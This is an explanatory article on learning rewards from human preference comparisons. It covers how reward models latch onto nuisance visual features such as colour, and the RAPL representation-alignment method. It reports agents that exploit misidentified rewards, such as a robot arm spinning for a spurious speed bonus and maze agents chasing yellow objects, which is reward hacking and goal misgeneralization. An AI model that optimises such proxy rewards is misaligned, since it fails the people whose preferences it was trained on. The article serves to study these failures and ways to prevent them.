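# Separating What Users Care About from Visual Appearance When Learning Rewards from Preferences

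## What a preference over videos is meant to teach

Preference-based reward learning is a way of teaching a robot, or another agent that learns by practice, a task that is hard to write down as a formula. A person watches pairs of short videos of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A learning program then fits a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, so that the videos the person picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The agent then practises until its behaviour scores well. Much of the method's appeal is that people can judge many things they could not demonstrate. The problem is that a video also shows a great deal that the person was not judging.

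*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated tabletop task. A robot arm faces two rectangular prisms and four cubes, each of which is red, green, or the same blue as a goal region on the table. The user wants the arm to push both prisms to the goal region at the same time, and would rather it left the cubes where they are. In the paper's picture of a good run, the arm grasps a green prism and uses it to push a red one. A user who picks that video approves of moving the prisms together and of moving them rather than the cubes. The video also shows the prisms' colours, which the user doesn't care about.

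Tian and colleagues assign each feature a role. Grouping is the semantic preference, which is about what happens in the scene. Shape is a low-level preference, which is about a low-level visual feature, a property of appearance such as colour, shape or texture. Colour is a distractor, or nuisance feature, which does not affect this user's preference. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) notes that nuisance variables have no bearing on the true reward but may be correlated with features that do. If every prism in the videos happened to be red, redness would predict the user's choices very well but would still be a nuisance feature.

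So "semantic" and "nuisance" mark different distinctions. The first concerns what kind of feature something is, and the second concerns whether the user cares about it. A robot that learned what happens and ignored how things look would push cubes on this table, because shape is part of how things look, even though the user cares about it. Semantic features can also be nuisances, as grouping is in a simpler two-dimensional version of the task. There, Tian and colleagues removed the grouping term from the user's reward, which left a user who wants the objects at the goal and does not mind how they get there.

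### The same feature for a different user

Whether a feature is a nuisance depends on the user. Tian and colleagues open their paper with someone who wants a robot to tidy a kitchen countertop and thinks plates should be stacked by colour. A method that always discarded colour would do well with the prisms but could not tell this person's correct stacks from jumbled ones. *TidyBot* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a household robot has a rule to put light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark-coloured ones in the closet.

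A robot's designer therefore cannot fix the list of nuisances before deployment. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* with the example of a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and then enters a home where the mug is glass. If the owner thinks of the glass object as just another mug, its material is irrelevant and the robot should handle it like the others, but if the owner thinks of it as a cup, material is part of what "my mug" means. Similarly, in their navigation experiments, colour is irrelevant to a user who wants the agent to go to any goal but determines the correct goal for a user who wants the yellow one.

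*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) uses a probabilistic model in which the features a robot should keep depend on the scene, the instruction and a hidden preference of the person giving it, such as wanting the robot to stay away from electronics. A robot given only the scene and the instruction has to average over the preferences the person might have. Comparisons are one way to find out which preference the person has.

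### From videos to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the pipeline that is the standard baseline in this field. An agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. It acts more or less at random at first and produces trajectories, which the program cuts into clips of one to two seconds and shows to a person in pairs. The person marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared. The program counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards the incomparable pairs. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average.

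The next step turns these votes into a reward model, and it needs an assumption about how a person's choice relates to reward. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from pairwise contests, closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Write $r(A)$ for the total reward of video $A$, summed over its frames. The probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

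$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The tabletop task supplies a case to work through, because its user is a simulated one whose true reward is a known formula. For each frame that reward is

$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert - 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lVert c_i - c_i^{\text{init}} \rVert,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances of the two prisms from the goal, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their positions, and the last term is a mild penalty for moving any of the four cubes from its starting place. The formula has no term for colour.

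Suppose that in video $A$ the prisms travel together, at distances 0.3 and 0.2 from the goal and 0.1 apart, and that in video $B$ one prism is already at the goal while the other waits 0.3 away. No cube moves in either. The frame in $A$ earns −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 and the frame in $B$ earns −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6. If the videos stay like this for ten frames, the totals are −4 and −6. The difference is 2, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that the user prefers $A$. (The distances are invented for the illustration.)

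In real use nobody knows the true reward, so the program uses the formula to estimate it from the recorded choices. It starts with a neural network whose scores are arbitrary and adjusts the network's weights to make those choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. With the numbers above, this value is 0.13 for a vote for $A$ and 2.13 for a vote for $B$, so a surprising vote changes the weights more. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 10 to every video's score would change no prediction. For that reason, Christiano and colleagues rescale the scores to a fixed average and spread before using them. They also allow a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

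In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it can. In the 2017 system, all the steps run at the same time, so people compare new clips from the improving policy and the reward model is updated with their answers. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely. The policy learns only from the reward model's predictions and has no direct access to the person. If predicted reward rises when the pushed object is red, training encourages the policy to push red objects.

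A reward model that works from images usually contains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short vector called an embedding. Tian and colleagues took an encoder that had already learned to classify photographs and replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers. The reward is a function of those numbers, so two images with the same embedding must get the same reward. This means the encoder limits what the reward can respond to. If the embedding loses the difference between a prism and a cube, no number of comparisons will teach the later stage to value prisms. The reward can also depend on colour if the embedding keeps it. For this reason, RAPL, the method that Tian and colleagues propose, uses the user's feedback to train the encoder.

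### What would count as success

The learned reward should change when the feature the user values changes, and stay fixed when only a nuisance feature does. Stated for a learned reward $\hat{r}$ and a pair of scenes $x$ and $y$, that makes two conditions:

1. If $x$ and $y$ differ only in a feature the user values, and the user prefers $x$, then $\hat{r}(x) > \hat{r}(y)$.
2. If $x$ and $y$ differ only in a nuisance feature, then $\hat{r}(x) = \hat{r}(y)$.

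On the tabletop, a pair for the first condition might show the prisms side by side in one scene and far apart in the other, with the farther prism the same distance from the goal in both. Another pair might show two prisms at the goal in one scene and two cubes there in the other. A pair for the second condition shows the same arrangement twice with the colours swapped. For the user with the plates, swapping the colours can turn a good stack into a bad one, and then the pair belongs under the first condition. The test therefore can't be written without knowing whose preference it is for.

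Neither condition is enough alone. A reward model that gives every scene the same score meets the second perfectly but is useless. A model that has learned grouping but also adds a bonus for red can meet the first, because the colours are equal in those pairs, and still go wrong in use. If the bonus adds up to 2 over a video, it equals the advantage of pushing the prisms together in the worked example, so a run that pushes red prisms one at a time would tie with a run that pushes green ones together. A trained network shouldn't be expected to give exactly equal scores to videos that differ only in colour. The nuisance effect only needs to be small relative to the differences the user cares about, so a colour effect of 0.1 would do little harm here.

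*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) applies much the same requirement one stage earlier, to the representation rather than the reward. The representation should capture all the relevant aspects of the task and none of the irrelevant ones. The paper's formal measure gives a higher score to a representation from which a linear map can recover the person's own, and subtracts a penalty for every extra dimension. The penalty addresses the second condition only indirectly, since an irrelevant feature such as colour can fit in a single dimension.

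Reward models for text should meet the same two conditions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turns these conditions into labels on artificial pairs of written answers, which are used to train a model that scores answers. When one answer is better on a quality that counts, such as factual accuracy, the target for the Bradley-Terry probability that it is preferred is 1. When the two answers differ in ways that should not count, the target is 0.5, a tie.

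### Why cameras make it harder

Much of the earlier work avoided the problem by not giving the reward model images. Engineers chose a short list of measurements, such as the positions of objects, and fitted the reward to those. The simulator describes the tabletop task with such a list of 34 numbers: ten for the arm, eighteen for the positions of the six objects in three dimensions, and six for their distances to the goal. A reward model that takes this list as input would automatically satisfy the second condition for colour, since repainting an object changes none of the numbers. The list also helps the model distinguish shapes, because whoever wrote it put the prisms and the cubes in separate, labelled entries.

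A camera image arrives with no such sorting. Position, shape, colour, the background and the arm itself all reach the network as pixel values, and no particular pixel is the colour entry that an engineer could delete. With a list, deletion is easy and it helps. Tien and colleagues tried it on a simulated arm that reaches for a target, where joint angles and joint speeds had no bearing on the true reward. Taking them out of the reward model's input improved the resulting policy drastically. (Their result is also a warning that a hand-built list can have nuisances in it.)

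Christiano and colleagues faced this problem with images in their Atari experiments. A reward model could have relied on the score displayed on the screen, so they covered it with a black rectangle in all seven games. Masking works when someone knows where the shortcut is and it stays in one place. It would not work for the colour of objects on a table, which moves with them. One of their agents, trained to keep level with other cars in a driving game, still had trouble when the background changed.

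Learning from images also takes more feedback. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, where the reward model took four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels. The tasks differ in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much more feedback images require. Collecting feedback on physical robots is slow in any case. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 preference rankings for a single task took about a day.

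Hand-built lists still do not suit most users, because they fail the first condition whenever the engineer has left out something the user values. The 34 numbers, for example, cannot represent a preference for sorting by colour. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives another example, in which a robot should keep away from a laptop when it is carrying an open cup but need not when the cup is closed. An existing method learned the same rule for both cups because its input held only the robot's state and the objects' positions. Two of the paper's own models received "open" as an explicit input and came close to zero error on the closed cup, but a person had to enter that attribute by hand. Bobu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to specify in advance everything that may matter to a person.

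A camera records the colour of the plates and may well show whether the cup is open, but it also records details that are irrelevant to the user's preference. Engineers used to select the relevant features by hand, and now the reward model has to learn that selection from the comparisons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that each comparison conveys at most one bit, and that the reward model can explain that bit by any feature that happens to correlate with it.

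## Why comparisons alone may not tell shape or size from colour

Suppose a user wants a robot to pick up the larger of two boxes. Each box is large or small and red or blue, and a simple reward model gives a box the score

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{size} + w_2 \cdot \text{colour},$$

where size is 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and colour is 1 for red and 0 for blue. The program has to learn the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ from comparisons. Now suppose that every large box in the videos happens to be red and every small one blue. These are confounded data: colour, a nuisance feature for this user, always goes with size.

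### Different rewards that fit the same votes

In each pair the large red box scores $w_1 + w_2$ and the small blue one scores 0, so the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(\text{large red} \succ \text{small blue}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 + w_2)}}.$$

The two weights appear only as a sum. If 95 of 100 votes go to the large red box, maximum likelihood (choosing the weights that make the recorded votes most probable) sets this probability to 0.95. That requires $w_1 + w_2 = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$, but any division of the sum between the two weights will do. With the sum rounded to 3, these three reward models all fit:

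| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Probability of large red over small blue | Probability of large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| (0, 3) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last column describes a pair that never occurs in the data. There the first model makes the user's choice, the second is undecided, and the third ranks the boxes the wrong way round. (The example has 95% agreement because unanimous votes bring in a separate difficulty. The likelihood would keep rising as the sum grew, and there would be no finite best estimate, a known drawback that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* analyses.)

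Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not separate the two weights. Going from 100 votes to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the sum $w_1 + w_2$ from about 0.46 to about 0.05, but leaves the difference $w_1 - w_2$ completely undetermined. A better method of fitting the weights would not help either, because a user who likes large boxes, a user who likes red ones and a user who likes both equally would all produce the same votes.

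Theoretical guarantees for preference learning allow for this. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as in the box example. They prove that the fitted weights $\hat{w}$ approach the true weights $w^*$ as comparisons accumulate, but their measure of distance depends on which pairs people compared. Leaving out a small correction term, it is

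$$\lVert \hat{w} - w^* \rVert_\Sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( (\hat{w} - w^*) \cdot (x_i - y_i) \big)^2,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the features of the two options in pair $i$. In the box data every feature difference is (1, 1). If the true weights are (3, 0) and the fitted ones are (0, 3), each term is $(-3 + 3)^2 = 0$. By this measure the fit is perfect, even though it has the user's preference backwards.

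Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the point beyond weighted sums. They show that when a Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences at all, the ideal fit recovers them for the pairs in the data. How far that carries over to other pairs depends on a quantity they call connectivity, and their bound on the error is inversely proportional to it. For weighted sums, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the compared pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. In the box data, that direction is "larger but less red", and the pairs don't vary in it at all, so the connectivity is zero and the bound is infinite.

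In their simulations with small neural networks, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They saw a similar pattern with real comparisons of written answers. A reward model trained on the SHP dataset separated winners from losers by smaller margins than one trained on the HH-RLHF dataset (8.8 against 10.8). But SHP had more than four times the connectivity to the test comparisons, and its model was more accurate (78.4% against 74.0%).

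### Pairs that break the correlation

What does help is a comparison between a large blue box and a small red one. The difference in reward is now $w_1 - w_2$. If this user again picks the larger box 95% of the time, maximum likelihood has two equations to satisfy:

$$w_1 + w_2 = 2.94, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = 2.94.$$

The only solution is $w_1 = 2.94$ and $w_2 = 0$. A user who liked red boxes would vote the other way on the new pairs, and the same calculation would give $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2.94$. Nobody has to specify in advance which feature is the nuisance. Other pairs work too. Comparing two red boxes of different sizes measures only the size weight, and comparing two large boxes of different colours measures only the colour weight. A user who cares only about size should choose each colour about half the time.

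In this small model, a few such pairs are enough to estimate the colour weight fairly well. With 1,000 votes divided equally between the two kinds of pair, the standard error of the colour weight is about 0.15. If only 20 of the 1,000 votes compare large blue boxes with small red ones, it is about 0.5, which is still small beside a size weight of 2.94. But a neural network has many more than two weights and can fit the 20 exceptions separately without changing how it scores other boxes. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes this pattern in image classifiers, where a network can fit the exceptions in its training set almost perfectly and still misclassify new examples of the same kind.

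Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the next question should be about the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover worst. For the box data, with a small constant in their formula set to 0.1, the squared score is 20 for large blue against small red, 5.2 for two red boxes of different sizes, and 0.95 for another large red against small blue. However, the rule needs a list of features, and with camera images the program would have to use whatever its encoder represents. The highest-scoring comparison also requires a large blue box. If nobody has one, a program can sometimes make the missing pairs artificially. The same kind of pair is useful for checking a finished model, as in a colour-swapped test, which reverses the correlation between colour and the preferred feature.

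Another response is to act cautiously with the available data. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible actions in which a policy that picks the action with the highest fitted reward falls, on average, at least 0.1 short of the best, however many comparisons it learns from. A pessimistic policy, which penalises actions whose features the comparisons cover poorly, has a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as the data grow. In the box example, a pessimistic policy would favour a large red box when there is one. But if the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one, both receive the same penalty, so pessimism doesn't help choose between them.

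### What decides when the data do not

Many reward models can fit confounded data equally well, so the one that training returns can depend on the starting weights. Most programs fit the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that improves the fit fastest. In the box data, both features differ by 1 in every pair, so that direction is always along (1, 1). Each step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and any initial difference between them remains. If the weights start at zero, training ends at about (1.47, 1.47). If they start at (0.5, −0.5), it ends at (1.97, 0.97).

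The numerical scale of the features matters as well. Suppose a program records red as 3 instead of 1. Nothing about the boxes or the user has changed, but the feature difference in each pair is now (1, 3). Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps the weights in that ratio, so they equal $(k, 3k)$ for some number $k$. The winner's margin over the loser is then

$$1 \cdot k + 3 \cdot 3k = 10k,$$

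of which $9k$ comes from colour. Colour has three times the scale but supplies 90% of the margin, because its weight grows three times as fast and then multiplies a number three times as large. To reach a margin of 2.94, the weights must be about 0.29 and 0.88. On the missing pair the large blue box scores 0.29 and the small red one 2.65, so the model gives the larger box only a 9% chance of being preferred. In general, if colour has $c$ times the scale of size, its share of the margin is $c^2/(1 + c^2)$, which is half for equal scales, 80% for $c = 2$ and 99% for $c = 10$. A penalty on the squared weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, produces the same split.

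Features in an image can differ in something like scale, but a network that learns from pixels has no short list of measurements that an engineer could put on the same scale. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They varied both properties in artificial datasets with two features. When each feature predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, networks relied on the larger feature even if it was the worse predictor, and this tendency was stronger in deeper networks.

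In the same experiments, linear models were nearly unbiased, whereas in the box example a linear model puts 90% of the margin on colour. These results are compatible because the two features in the experiments were only partly correlated. The data therefore included cases where the features disagreed, which determine a linear model's weights, while the box example has no such cases. The result for nonlinear networks is more worrying, because they favoured the more available feature even though the data included these cases.

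Hermann and colleagues then repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, in which each object's colour carried one of the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the colour of the object that covered more pixels, even when the smaller object's colour predicted the label better. On a robot's tabletop, the same bias would favour the background or a large patch of paint over the outline of a small prism.

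### Which visual features networks learn first

Several studies suggest that neural networks pick up colour more easily than shape. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network can recognise a colour category from a single pixel, whereas shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) examined untrained networks with random weights. A simple classifier using the networks' internal activity could identify an object's colour most accurately, then its shape, then its texture. At the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, it identified colour perfectly. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) found that simpler features dominated early in the training of a larger network and more complex ones emerged gradually. Colour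 could be identified from activity throughout that network.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) comes closest to the box problem, because several cues in its training data predicted the label equally well. On simple drawn shapes, one network learned scale before shape and shape before orientation. Quite different types of network favoured cues in a consistent order, and when the experimenters left out the dominant cue, another became dominant. Size and shape may therefore not be equally easy to learn when they compete with the same nuisance feature.

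More recent work tracks the order in which networks learn features during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two groups, with colour as an easy but misleading clue. The networks learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches of images weakened it. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) breaks images down into wave patterns and finds that simple networks first use the strength of each pattern and only later use how the patterns line up, which carries much of the information about edges and outlines.

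Lim and colleagues explain the speed difference mathematically. In the simplest case they treat, the error along each direction of variation in the data shrinks like $e^{-\eta \lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is larger for directions in which the data vary more. If size and colour varied independently and colour had three times the scale, it would have nine times the variance and its error would shrink nine times as fast. They also find that when examples within a group differ considerably, the dominant features keep a larger influence after training, and techniques that limit the network's margins do not necessarily remove this advantage.

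All of these experiments concern classification rather than preferences. The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, a standard classification method, applied to the difference between two scores. Similar pressures should therefore act on a reward model, but this doesn't establish how large they are in practice. In the digit experiment, colour sometimes indicated the wrong digit, which left errors that the network could remove only by learning the digits. If colour and digit had matched perfectly, there would have been no such errors.

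### Colour against shape in a maze

The best-known demonstration of a colour shortcut in an agent is a 2022 experiment in which Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went for the gem, as if they had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result on a much larger scale, training more than 1,000 agents and testing them over more than 10 million episodes.

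To make that practical, the researchers simplified the environment. Every maze was five squares by five with no dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They also redrew the objects in pure colours, because in the original mazes the line had vanished from the agent's low-resolution view about half the time. They then tested each agent on 1,000 unseen mazes. Since an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, they treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

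In the first experiment they trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and the mazes it sees. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line. Someone who had run only the second test might have concluded that these agents cared about shape.

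This happens because of how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, a yellow line looks the same in the red grid as in the green one, so an agent can find it using either. These two channels are confounded, as size and colour are in the box data. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line against black, but can detect a green line or a yellow gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, preferences split roughly evenly, and many agents showed no strong preference. These agents differed only in their seed. In the linear model, too, the starting weights determine whatever the data leave undetermined.

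An agent's preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variance in its preference for a yellow gem over a red line. Channel choice therefore explains much of the apparent preference for colour over shape, but not all. One agent liked green lines best, then red lines, then yellow gems, so it may have learned something about both shape and colour. It also remains unexplained why agents that learned to find a red line on black split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. They had only one channel to use, and the authors expected them to generalise correctly.

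These agents received a correct reward of 10 points for reaching the goal and never learned from preferences. Their policy was ambiguous because "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" earned the same reward in training. When a reward model is fitted to confounded comparisons, the same ambiguity arises earlier, in the reward itself, so even a perfectly trained policy would pursue whichever feature the model had learned to reward. The mazes are also very simple, and the authors would expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

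### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien and colleagues made what they describe as the first systematic study of this problem in preference learning. Their reward models received measurements such as positions, joint angles and forces instead of images, so the results concern spurious correlations in general rather than visual ones. In the three main tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a target (Reacher), feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

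The authors took a policy trained on the true reward and mixed in varying amounts of random action, which produced a range of good and bad trajectories. They then labelled every pair according to the true reward. The three training sets contained 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, and the test set had 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories. After fitting a reward model, they trained a policy on it for a million steps. These are the results with the largest training set, averaged over three runs:

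| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Policy success with the learned reward | Policy success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In every task, the poor policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the good policy trained on the true reward (on Reacher, 45.0 against 3.4), so the poor results came from the learned reward, not from a failure in policy training. More data raised success in the feeding task from 0.057 with the smallest set to 0.603 with the largest, but helped much less in the other two tasks.

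The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, high-reward states were slightly more likely to have high joint speed, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. That weight had little effect on ordinary trajectories. But during policy training, the arm began to spin far faster than in any of the comparisons, and the small weight multiplied by a very large speed outweighed the rest of the reward. This is the same scale effect as in the box example, but it appears later, when the policy itself increases the nuisance feature.

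In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the person's mouth from the front, so the spoon's distance to the mouth and its signed position along that line rose and fell together. The reward model learned the signed position instead of the distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Comparisons between a spoon at the mouth and one behind the head would have exposed the mistake, but the data contained few of them.

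When Tien and colleagues deleted irrelevant measurements (distractors) from the input on Reacher, performance improved gradually, almost in proportion to the number deleted. Deletion did not help in the feeding task, because the model was misusing a measurement that the reward does depend on, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Itch scratching still failed without distractors, and performance improved sharply only when they added a ready-made measurement of whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

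None of this showed up reliably in test accuracy. In some cases a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that had learned from less data. A larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the trajectories used for the comparisons, but further from it on the states the trained policy visited. The test comparisons came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training comparisons, so they had the same gaps. In the box example, the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) would get identical scores on any test set made of large red and small blue boxes.

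A preliminary experiment suggests that fresh comparisons of the policy's current behaviour do not always correct these errors, even though a person who sees the arm spinning can vote against it. Ten trajectories from the latest policy were compared with one another and with the old ones, the reward model and the policy were updated, and the process was repeated 50 times. Test error stayed very low, but the policy remained poor. The experiment does not establish why. On HalfCheetah, however, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger datasets produced rewards that roughly agreed with the true one.

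### Why a low error is no guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that this gap between accuracy and behaviour can arise however small the error is. They define a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over the data, divided by the true reward's range. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

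Their theorem shows that if the states and actions of a high-regret policy make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, there is a reward model with average error below $\varepsilon$ for which that policy is optimal. The proof constructs this model by raising the true reward to its maximum for every state and action the bad policy visits and leaving the rest unchanged. The change affects less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data and never exceeds the full range of the reward, so the average error is below $\varepsilon$. The bad policy now receives the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can do better.

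For example, if a spinning arm appeared in 0.9% of the data, a reward model could overrate spinning as much as possible and still have an average error below 1%. It would also predict most comparisons from the same data well, since its rewards would match the true ones on almost all of that data. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, a common safeguard.

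They also prove that a sufficiently small error does guarantee low regret if the data give every combination of state and action a positive probability. How small the error must be depends on how rarely the data include the states and actions that matter. No realistic image dataset includes every possible scene, and scenes with a large blue box may be missing. Their other theorem establishes that a misleading reward model with low error exists, but not that training will find it. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, ordinary training did find such models.

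## Learning the user's sense of similarity: the RAPL method

A reward model trained on comparisons must learn from them both which image features matter and how much reward each one is worth. In Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), Tian and colleagues use people's rankings only to learn which features matter. They train an encoder to represent videos as similar when the user considers them similar. After that, no reward model has to be fitted. A program compares the robot's run with a video of the task done well, and the closer the match, the higher the reward.

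Scoring behaviour by resemblance is an old idea in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The right reward is one that makes the robot's behaviour indistinguishable from the person's ideal behaviour. But a run with red prisms is indistinguishable from the same run with green ones only if the person ignores colour, so the method needs that person's measure of resemblance.

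### Similarity as a list of triplets

Numerical ratings of similarity are awkward to use because one person's 7 may be another's 5. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares language models with human judgements of words, gives this as the reason for asking instead whether one item is more like a second or a third. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, define a representation by which of the two items it places closer to the first in every such comparison, and RAPL applies their definition to videos.

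Write $\phi(o)$ for the sequence of embeddings that an encoder $\phi$ produces from the frames of video $o$, and $d$ for a distance between two such sequences. The triplet-based representation space of $\phi$ is

$$S_\phi = \{(o^i, o^j, o^k) : d(\phi(o^i), \phi(o^j)) < d(\phi(o^i), \phi(o^k))\}.$$

The definition lists every case in which the first of three videos is closer to the second than to the third. It uses only the order of the distances, so it can compare encoders with different units or numbers of dimensions. A set of 100 videos gives 485,100 distinct comparisons.

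If $\phi_H$ is the user's own representation and $\phi_R$ is the robot's, the alignment problem is

$$\min_{\phi_R} \ell(S_{\phi_R}, S_{\phi_H}),$$

where $\ell$ penalises disagreement between the two lists. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measure alignment as the share of triplets on which the two agree. Nobody can solve the problem exactly, since the user's representation is in the user's head and the possible videos are endless. RAPL therefore works with a small sample, 150 triplets in the main simulated experiments.

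In theory, an aligned encoder should need less feedback later. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by answering triplet questions. If the two disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of triplets, the disagreement acts like noise on a communication line, and the number of questions grows by a factor of at least $1/(1 - H(\varepsilon))$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. This factor is about 1.9 when they disagree on 10% of triplets and 5.3 when they disagree on 25%. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements, and the best-aligned models were far better at learning new categories from a few examples. However, those judgements came from 1,200 people and concerned general resemblance between pictures, whereas RAPL needs one person's view of what matters in one task.

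### From a ranking to a distance

In RAPL, the user ranks three videos from best to worst instead of judging which ones look alike. The program then converts the ranking into a similarity judgment. If the user's reward satisfies $r^*(o^i) > r^*(o^j) > r^*(o^k)$, the program records that $o^i$ is closer to $o^j$ than to $o^k$, using the best video as the anchor for both distances. The reasoning is that similarity here means similarity in what the user cares about, and the middle video is closer in quality to the best one than the worst is.

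The Bradley-Terry model then takes the following form, with $d_{ij}$ short for the distance between videos $i$ and $j$:

$$P(i \text{ closer to } j \text{ than to } k) = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{e^{-d_{ij}} + e^{-d_{ik}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d_{ik} - d_{ij})}}.$$

This is the formula for reward learning with minus the distance to the anchor in place of the reward. Training adjusts the encoder to make the recorded rankings as probable as possible. (The RAPL papers call this maximum likelihood but print a sum of probabilities, where maximum likelihood would normally sum their logarithms.)

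### Matching the frames of two videos

The distance has to compare whole videos. Comparing the first frame with the first, the second with the second and so on would penalise a robot that did the right thing slightly later than the person. RAPL uses optimal transport instead, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video to those of another, given a cost for each pair of frames. Each of the $T$ frames has weight $1/T$. A transport plan $\mu$ is a table whose entry $\mu_{t,t'}$ gives the amount of weight that frame $t$ of the first video sends to frame $t'$ of the second, so every row and every column must add up to $1/T$. With $c$ as the cost, the distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

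$$d_{ij} = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{t'=1}^{T} c\big(\phi(o_i^t), \phi(o_j^{t'})\big)\, \mu_{t,t'}.$$

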